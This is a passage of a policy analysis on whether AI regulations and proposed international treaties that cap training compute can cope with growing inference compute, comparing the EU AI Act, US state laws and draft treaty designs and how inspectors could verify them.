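Falling prices matter more to someone with a fixed budget. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year, so a small group could wait until it could afford the task. But much of the fall comes from new and better models, so it might slow under a treaty that restricted training. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also objected that the cost of open-ended work includes failed attempts, checking and human approval, which probably fall more slowly in cost than a benchmark answer.

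### More capacity in more places

The world's capacity for inference is growing faster than its raw computing power. To write each token, chips have to fetch the model's parameters and the stored results of earlier text from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips using an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used that index and found that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, and an authority that counted only FLOP/s would miss that gain.

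Inference is also easier to spread over many sites. During training, the chips repeatedly combine their adjustments to a single set of parameters, so they need very fast connections. At inference, each copy of the model can work alone. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. The copies can be in different countries because they only have to exchange text, and a copy writing 35 tokens per second produces only a few hundred bytes per second.

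Ord expects this to weaken several kinds of oversight. Governments could no longer find the most capable systems just by watching the largest data centres, and export controls and identity checks on cloud customers would have to cover many more suppliers. Much of the hardware is already outside the leading companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

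Small sites have a disadvantage because chips can fetch the parameters once and use them for many requests at the same time. In Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6, output kept rising until the rack was handling about 870 requests at once. A site with only a few users would waste much of its capacity. But someone using repeated sampling can fill a rack with hundreds of attempts at one problem, so the disadvantage applies mainly to long single chains of reasoning.

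### Fewer copies and slower effects

Needing a lot of inference compute also helps governance, because it limits how widely anyone can use a new capability at first. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run many copies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the number in the millions. Ord points out that if the model needs 100 times more inference than an equally capable one that relied on training, the company can give it only 1% as many tasks. That would mean running tens of thousands of copies instead of millions. The company could instead keep the same number of copies and let each work 100 times more slowly, which might make them slower than people.

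Ord thinks the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the people they could replace. Policymakers could then see what these systems do, and safety researchers could study them, before the systems had large effects on the economy. The company that built them would also earn less from them at first, so it would have less money to buy chips and run more copies.

This delay may be short. At Roodman and Bye's rate of 13-fold a year, a 100-fold cost penalty would disappear in less than two years. The number of possible copies is also growing. Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate is that there could soon be nearly 2 billion AI agents if they run on cheap models. If each needed 100 times more compute, there could still be 20 million.

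The delay also offers little protection when one success is enough. Ord argues that heavy inference makes stolen and open-weight models less useful to anyone who wants to run them at scale, but could increase the risk from someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon. That person needs only a few good answers, and more models could provide them if extra inference improved their performance enough.

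## Do existing laws count inference compute, and how could they?

The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models are subject to the strictest rules. None of them counts the compute used to run a finished model. The gap is narrower in the EU, where developers have to count much of the inference they do during training and officials can also act on the basis of a model's capabilities.

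### What the EU counts

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives that figure, although the Digital Omnibus amendments changed other parts of the Act.

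According to the Act's explanatory recitals, the total covers any work meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Customers run the model after deployment, so their inference doesn't count. Inference during development often does count under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

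A developer that generates private synthetic data also counts the compute for samples it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning, but they include any compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. By the same reasoning as for discarded samples, the model's attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning should count too. The developer can leave out the compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores those attempts.

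This closes much of the loophole for developers who use inference to train a stronger model. The developer in the earlier example used 6 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 10^25 FLOP to generate training data, so its total under the guidelines is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

Two exemptions leave part of that route open. First, developers needn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public text. The developer in the example could publish its data and perhaps remove most of the 10^25 FLOP from its total, though competitors could then use the data, and the guidelines don't specify whether it could also leave out the discarded attempts. Second, developers needn't count the compute used to train a teacher model used in distillation. They must still count the compute used to generate the teacher's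 private text for the student, but this may be less than 1% of the compute that went into the teacher, so the unreleased-teacher route that Pistillo and Villalobos described stays largely open.

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so fine-tuning after release also adds to the training compute total. Another company that modifies the model usually takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances. Giving the model more inference compute without training it does not count toward that third.

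Developers can estimate their total with the 6ND formula or from the number of chips they used, the chips' speed, and how long and how heavily they used them. The formula covers only tokens the model trained on, so a developer that uses it must add the compute used to generate data separately. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may actually have used 1.17 × 10^25.

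### How far the Commission can reach below 10^25

The Commission can designate a model whose training compute is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that only one of them relates to compute.

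Since 2 August, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

But the Commission first has to find the model. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, the guidelines limit this duty to models that cross the compute threshold and to large modifications of models already in the top class. A developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP therefore doesn't have to report that extra inference has brought it to the frontier. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its new powers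 began.

The stricter duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but if the Commission designates a model below it, they apply only once the Commission tells the developer of its decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The legal standard may be a bigger problem than the delay. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the guidelines say this level isn't fixed. If extra inference compute improves large and small models alike, a small model could become much more dangerous without ever matching the most advanced ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, which concerns harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". That definition fits a popular product better than a single user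 who runs a model for a long time on a few dangerous tasks.

Ord reports that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess their most advanced models. This should help reveal capabilities that a test with a small token budget would miss. But the Code's risk assessments cover only models already in the systemic-risk class, so they don't help find models below it. Developers can also show compliance in other ways.

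Pressure to change the threshold in 2026 has come mostly from the number of models crossing it rather than from inference. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritized reviewing the compute threshold but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep the number manageable, it will have to rely more on designation, but it has postponed work on the criteria for that.

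### What the American laws count

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition names reinforcement learning, which the European guidelines don't, but it doesn't mention synthetic data, so officials would have to decide whether generating it counts as part of training.

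New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that legislators passed in 2025 required the compute to have cost over $100 million, but it also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost over $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's definition of covered models instead.

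New York thus dropped a rule aimed at one way around a training threshold, but the rule had a large gap. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could have distilled a fairly large model without coming under the law.

The final law also does not cover those most likely to use heavy inference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. Such a company could run one of those models with a million times the usual inference compute without taking on a frontier developer's duties.

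Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. An audit can show whether a covered company follows its own safety rules, but it doesn't extend the law to companies it leaves out.

These laws follow the pattern of President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order also had a trigger for data centres able to perform more than 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. The government would have learned from this where a lot of computing capacity was, but not how much inference any model received. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Caputo notes.

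### One model under each law

Suppose a company trains a compute-optimal model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model uses about 4.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token by the square-root rule. The company normally lets it write 10,000 tokens per task, but 10 million on a few hard problems.

By Ord's rule of thumb, this thousandfold increase makes the model perform as if it had been trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. It would match a model trained at the European threshold with less than three times its normal inference compute, and one trained at the Californian threshold with about 70 times. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most language tasks, gains would stop at the equivalent of one order of magnitude more training compute. If so, the model would perform as if trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the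 Californian one.

| Law | Threshold in FLOP | Share of the threshold used | Is there another way to cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 50% | The Commission can designate it by its capabilities |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 5% | Not through the definition of a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 5% | Not through the definition of a frontier model |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | 5% | The Secretary of Commerce could have set other technical conditions |

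The EU still imposes some duties. The Commission generally treats any model that can write text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train as a general-purpose model. The company would have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It would also have to track its compute, because another 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning or private data generation would bring the model to the systemic-risk threshold. But it wouldn't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities at 10 million tokens or any other budget unless the Commission designated it.

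In California and New York, no frontier-model duties apply to the model. If the same company had also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the company would be a frontier developer, but its transparency reports would cover the larger model. The result would presumably be the same in Illinois if its threshold matches the other two states'.

The result is less certain if the company keeps the model for its own staff. Ord writes that the European threshold leads to oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal study that found the Act applies to AI systems used internally, with narrow exceptions. But Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would cover inference.

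### Adding inference to the training total

Lawmakers couldn't close the gap simply by adding inference compute to training compute. In the case above, a task of 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose converting the extra inference into the training compute that would have the same effect. For most tasks, they count two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference as about two of training. For mathematics and programming, they count five to six as three to four of training. The threshold would then apply to the converted total. Using their figures for most tasks, the model in the example would count as 5 × 10^26 FLOP and come under all the laws.

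If regulators assumed that somebody would eventually use the full amount of inference, this would be equivalent to lowering the threshold:

| | Current threshold | After allowing for most tasks | After allowing for mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^23 |

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would catch far too many harmless models. The Commission also starts to treat models as general-purpose at this level, so nearly every general-purpose model in the EU would move into the systemic-risk class. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves point out that hundreds of models exceeded 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2024, and more exceeded 10^22, and that regulators would struggle to monitor inference on so many.

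Counting only the inference a model receives would cover fewer models, but a developer couldn't know before training whether the law would apply, because that would depend on how customers used the model. A customer could also avoid a limit on inference per request by making 1,000 separate requests and choosing the best answer. The company running the model could check its own logs for this, but nobody could reliably check for it with a downloaded open-weight model.

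The proposal also needs a better baseline. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but their normal figure for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is about 10^11 FLOP, roughly enough for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would use about 1,000 times as much. If the rule were read literally, writing a few paragraphs would put a model over the European threshold. A workable version would have to set a normal answer length for each kind of task, and regulators would have to revise those lengths as reasoning models wrote more.

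### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, for example 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. The lower threshold would cover the model in the example if its developer had trained it to reason at length.

A developer could usually tell in advance whether the rule would apply, since it plans the pre-training and reasoning stages. A regulator could check the pre-training figure against records of chip use and test whether the model's scores rise when it writes more tokens. It would be harder to say how much reasoning training is enough for the lower threshold to apply. Almost any modern language model has had some, so in practice the lower threshold might become the only one that mattered.

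A second, lower threshold would cover more companies, but not hundreds at first. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24. Those numbers have surely grown since. Many of the added models would be harmless, so the duties at the lower threshold would need to be light, such as notifying the regulator and reporting a few test results. Ord acknowledges that a second threshold would add complexity and reduce the clarity that is the main advantage of a single threshold.

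There would still be ways around the rule. The small Llama 3 model that Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 times per problem wasn't a reasoning model, and it took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is below Ord's lower threshold. A second company could also take an ordinary model, such as the one in the example, and teach it to reason. A reasoning stage like DeepSeek-R1's, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would take 12% of the compute used to train the original model, well below the one-third at which the EU normally makes the company modifying a model responsible. The rule would have to specify whether it covers the original developer or the second company.

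### Capability tests at a stated budget

Regulators could instead test what a model can do when given a large amount of inference compute. Ord notes that the EU could move towards this under Article 51, while California would need to change SB 53. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, included a version of this idea. It covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks. The legislature dropped this wording from the final bill.

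A good test would catch the fewest harmless models, because it measures the dangerous ability itself. But a developer couldn't be certain whether the law covered its model until after training. It could forecast the result from smaller models, and the Commission already accepts forecasts as evidence when a developer argues that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced. Forecasts would be less reliable close to the limit, where developers would need them most.

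The law would also have to state the budget for the test. AISI warns that a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so the choice of budget could greatly change the result. A fixed number of tokens would soon be out of date and would treat a token from a small model the same as one from a large model. A budget in money would adjust automatically as prices fell, but the same model could then fail the test one year and pass it the next.

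A large company could afford the compute. Suppose a regulator wanted ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 50 million output tokens per attempt. Generating those tokens with the example model would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of its training compute, and would cost about $14,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. If processing the agents' input took 100 times as much compute as generating their output, the total would be about $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million to train the model. That would be a significant expense for a small developer, so lawmakers couldn't sensibly require the full test from everyone.

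A government institute with access to the model could repeat the developer's tests, so the results are easier to verify than a count of all the inference that customers use. The EU's unit has 36 people, so it could do this for only a few models and would still need some way to choose them.

### Duties for companies

Laws could also regulate the companies that develop advanced AI instead of individual models. Ord thinks the case for this grows stronger if companies use inference to improve models they keep private, and points to a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. For example, a law could require any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research to report the capabilities of its strongest systems, including those that only its staff use.

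Such a company would know in advance that the law covered it, and auditors could check its spending in its accounts. The law would cover some harmless models, but few companies. It would apply whether a new capability came from training, inference or better software, so this approach addresses the loophole well when the developer is large.

Existing state laws only partly close the loophole. California places extra requirements on large developers based on revenue, and New York's law also separates large frontier developers from others, but in both states a company must first train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to count as a large developer. The 2025 version of New York's law used a threshold of over $100 million in total spending on training frontier models. At Heim and Koessler's price, a company could spend that amount training 28 models like the one in the example, and none of them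 would count towards the total.

Company-based rules would do little about a small group running an open-weight model, or about a small developer whose model turned out to be unusually strong. Caputo's concern that many lesser-known companies might reach the frontier also applies here, because a spending threshold would miss any that did so cheaply.

### Declaring the inference budget

Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's Code of Practice that don't require a new threshold. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for a single call to the model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, they would also keep full records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

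These rules would cover the same models as the Code does now, so developers could easily tell whether the rules applied, and they would catch no additional harmless models. But for the same reason, they would do nothing about the main loophole. The model in the example is below 10^25 FLOP, so its developer wouldn't have to declare a budget unless the Commission had already designated the model. The reforms are better suited to a model that passes its tests and later becomes more capable with more inference.

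Auditors could check a declared budget against the technical specification and logs of the developer's service. A limit per call would still not cover repeated sampling or teams of agents, which spread their work over many calls. Caparelli Piochi recognises that developers of open-weight models could publish a recommended budget but not enforce it. Records of a model's reasoning help only if the written steps reflect how the model produced the answer.

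Ansari surveyed 20 ways to govern inference. Fifteen use technology that a major company already runs commercially, but that technology works mainly when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a capable state running its own models. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does.

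### The threshold as a filter

Defenders of training thresholds can accept that all of these methods measure danger better than compute does, and still want regulators to use compute to decide where to look first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and can't replace one another. In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but values it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

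This defence works better in the EU than in the American states. The Commission can legally place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, and Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as only one of several routes into that class. But the Commission lacks information about how models below the threshold perform with a large inference budget. The EU could ask developers of models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP for a short report on this, and use the results to decide which models to examine. This would combine Ord's lower threshold with a capability test, and the full duties would apply only to developers whose models did well.

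California and New York use the 10^26 FLOP threshold as both the initial filter and the final test for frontier models, so a model below it does not qualify, however well it performs. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that the state may someday need another law for models behind the frontier.

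## Could an international cap on training hold if inference were left free?

The cap of 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's technical governance team proposes is part of a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the draft:

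- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who can see all the code and data.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an older model further.
- Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips must keep it at a declared site that inspectors monitor.

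By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The earlier estimate of five years assumed more precise and therefore slower arithmetic. People with unmonitored chips could easily pass the lower limit but would need a long time to pass the upper one.

None of these limits applies to running a finished model, including one that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so the draft limits their further training but not their use. Someone relying on heavy inference could therefore start with a model well above the cap, such as Llama 3 70B, which took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Companies could also keep running their best private models at monitored sites. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning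 alone for one of its models.

### Why the draft leaves inference free

Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Access to inference is also a reason for countries to join, because members can still use their chips under supervision, while the coalition would try to keep chips from everyone else. They also think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous.

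A cap on training that leaves inference free works only if existing models are reasonably safe however people run them. If a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference already exists, Scher and colleagues write, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". They say the same of a model that could automate much of AI research, since it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware. In August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem to them capable enough for this. They thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but named inference scaling as an early sign that this could change.

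Models have improved a lot since then. The open-weight model that built working attacks on Firefox is far from superintelligence, but it shows that an already released model can be dangerous through inference alone. A cap on future training wouldn't affect such a model.

The draft has some protection against unexpected gains. Article I bans developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", which would include reaching it through inference. The treaty's technical body can also test new models and lower the training limits. In an emergency, its director could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Lowering the limits would not take away models that people already had, however. The draft's text provides for testing models trained under the treaty but not unmodified older ones, even though the accompanying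 notes cite an old model improved by new prompting methods as a reason for testing.

### Research into better ways to run a model

A cap on training could also fail if somebody finds a much better way to run a permitted model. The inference technique that let the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct match larger reasoning models was one such improvement.

The draft doesn't clearly restrict such research. Article VIII lists better methods for training general-purpose models, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, and better chips. A separate definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Under this wording, researchers could probably keep working on search, repeated sampling and teams of agents.

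This conflicts with the notes to Article VIII, where Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover advances in inference algorithms as well as training algorithms. The treaty's text can be read that way, because it restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence, and the word "includes" before its list of such research suggests that the list is not exhaustive. The technical body could also add inference methods to the list later. But a researcher who relied on the definition could reasonably think that work on inference algorithms was legal, so negotiators would need to settle the point in the treaty.

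Even a clear ban would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues rely partly on how few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and monitor where they work. But testing a new way to run a model doesn't require a large training run, and sixteen unmonitored chips could generate about as many tokens a day as 14,000 Meta employees use. If agents do the research, inspectors will also have fewer people to interview. MIRI similarly argues, in explaining its training limits, that checking compliance with research restrictions would be harder if many people had models that could do AI research.

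The draft would slow the growth of inference indirectly, by restricting research into more efficient chips and letting the United States and China limit how many chips manufacturers produce each year. These measures would make the price of inference fall more slowly than it does now, but they wouldn't stop anyone from concentrating existing chips on a few important problems.

### Banning the use of larger models

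*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but applies it to possessing and using models as well as developing them. Nobody could legally run Llama 3 70B, for example, even for a single short answer. Anyone using a model trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards.

Miotti's treaty doesn't limit how much inference people can use with a permitted model, or how fast they can run it. Governments would instead review the training limit at least once a year, partly because new prompting techniques could make smaller models dangerous.

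The two drafts differ most over older models. Miotti's ban on use would stop companies from offering models above the cap to the public, which would remove most of the loophole for those models. But Scher and colleagues don't think governments can prevent people from using models that are already public. A group with its own copy and a few chips could ignore the ban with little risk of being caught, while law-abiding users would lose many of the AI services they have now.

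### Limiting the speed of inference

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* calls for hard limits on running AI as well as training it. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* sets these limits at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s.

The total extends Aguirre's strict definition of training compute to a single output, such as an answer or a computer program. It counts every computation that could have changed the output, including the inference that produced it, back to the point where a person made a significant change.

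Under this rule, repeated sampling can't hide compute. If a program generates 1,000 answers and picks one that passes a test, all 1,000 count, because a different result in any of them could have changed the program's choice. This holds even if the user spreads the attempts over several cloud providers, although somebody would have to trace them all. The rule is less clear if a person picks the answer. In the examples in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, trained models that a person judges and discards don't count, and a user might argue that discarded answers shouldn't either.

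The chapter applies the limit of 10^27 FLOP to everything behind an output, while an example in the appendixes applies it to training alone. The difference hardly matters for a single task, because training a compute-optimal model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would leave half the allowance for inference, enough to write about 120 trillion tokens.

The limit on speed is also far higher than exploiting the loophole would require. By the square-root rule, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^27 FLOP uses about 5.8 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it could write about 17 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 copies writing 35 tokens per second each. If inspectors measured the chips' peak speed instead of the work they did, and the chips ran at a tenth of that peak, the limit would still allow about 1.7 million tokens per second. The 1,000 agents in Anthropic's second Fermat project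 together averaged about 19,000 tokens per second.

Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, would be well within the limit too. At Aguirre's maximum speed, it could write a 1,000-token answer in about a fiftieth of a second.

A much lower limit would have to apply to individual chips. One copy of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, writing 35 tokens per second, performs about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a single H100 can in principle perform more than 150 times that. A user could also stay under any speed limit by running the model more slowly for longer.

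Aguirre intends the speed limit to keep AI from operating too quickly, and both limits to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. He accepts that compute limits are blunt and, unless quite low, are unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. The proposal therefore adds strict legal liability and licensing for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

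| Proposal | Limit on training | Can people use older models above the limit? | Limit on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | None |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | No | None for permitted models, but safeguards above 10^21 FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | No, though no model was above it when Aguirre wrote | 10^20 FLOP/s |

### Telling training from inference

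All three proposals need inspectors who can recognise a prohibited training run. If inference is unrestricted, the inspectors must also rule out training without stopping the permitted work.

One method is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. When several groups train one model, they must repeatedly combine their adjustments to its parameters. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters, so a full set of adjustments is about 180 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending one set over a connection of one million bits per second would take 17 days. The same connection could carry the text generated by several hundred copies of the model.

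The limit can't apply within a group, because a large model may need dozens of closely connected chips just to run, so each group could still train a model by itself. By the draft's figures, 72 H100s would need about 160 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Developers can also compress the adjustments or exchange them less often, which makes a slow connection less of an obstacle. The draft restricts research into such methods.

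Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body limit how fast chips do arithmetic. Chips generating text often wait for data from memory and may run at only a tenth of their peak speed, while chips in a training run can reach half. A limit at a fifth of peak speed would therefore more than halve the speed of training but hardly affect text generation. But it would slow agents that read a lot of text, because reading uses the arithmetic units more heavily than generating does.

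The operator would also declare which model the chips ran and what inputs it received, so that inspectors could rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would help inspectors notice undeclared work. Scher and colleagues think inspectors will need continuing physical access to the sites until chips have better security features. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

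Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because so much of it is inference. Many groups of chips could generate the model's attempts at each problem and send the text to one well-connected group, which would update the model. At most of those groups, power use and traffic would look much like an ordinary AI service's. Inspectors would have to notice the new parameters being sent back to the groups, or find that the declared model no longer gave the same results.

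The draft counts reinforcement learning as training. It doesn't specify whether the total includes the compute a model used to generate training text before the run began, so the developer in the earlier example might count only its final run of 10^23 FLOP and leave out the 10^25 FLOP it used to generate the data. But because the final run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, the inspectors would see the training data and could refuse to approve the run. This approval step may do more than the limit itself to prevent developers from using inference to train stronger models.

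### Controls on inference itself

A treaty could go further and regulate how people use a finished model, but the tools for this suit a national regulator better than a treaty between rivals. The commercially available tools in Ansari's survey include counting the tokens in each request, identifying customers, limiting how fast they can send requests, and filtering answers. Most of these depend on the company that runs the model, and Ansari rates only whether the components exist, not whether a government could trust the results.

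Rival governments would want evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, and those mechanisms are further from use:

- A chip can run a model in a sealed area and prove what ran there. Ansari expects it to take about two or three years to make this available for ordinary AI services.
- A computer can produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, or a chip can attach a certificate to each answer. Both need roughly five to ten more years of research.

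Ansari considers even these mechanisms inadequate against a capable state. The readiness estimates are one researcher's, but a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing on five and being slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

Controls on inference would also intrude on everyone who uses AI, including people asking about their health or legal problems. Aguirre tries to avoid this by having chips report only how much computation they perform, with no access to the data or models. But inspectors couldn't use those figures to distinguish 10,000 people asking one question each from one person making 10,000 attempts at the same dangerous problem. They would need to know at least who sent the requests, and often what the requests contained.

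Militaries and intelligence agencies would object as well. Scher and colleagues expect to need gentler inspection methods at sensitive sites even for a treaty that restricts only training and research. If governments also had to show what they were using AI for, fewer might join.

### Finding hidden sites

Any cap depends on finding the chips. The table gives the draft's estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach its limits, and its authors' view of how hard those clusters are to find.

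| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

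Satellites can identify the largest sites by their buildings, heat and power lines. They are less useful for sites with 1,000 chips, and for smaller sites authorities would have to rely more on sales records, informants and physical inspections. A hundred H100s draw about 70 kilowatts, so they could run in an ordinary commercial building. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records wouldn't account for every chip. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

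Hidden sites become harder to find as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 1,000 chips 12 days would take 12 chips the same time four years later, few enough to fall below the draft's limit. This trend is one of their main reasons for restricting research. Using extra inference to cut the necessary training compute tenfold would match the reduction from about two years of such progress.

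Restricting inference would make the search even harder, because inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters than they do for a cap on training. An evader could put 15 chips in each of 100 buildings and run separate attempts at one problem in all of them. The attempts wouldn't need to be connected, whereas a training run split up this way would need fast connections or new methods.

### A lower cap with a safety margin

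Governments could leave inference free and lower the training cap enough to compensate. They wouldn't have to monitor how people use AI, and existing models would stay available. The main loss would be new models, though the draft already allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

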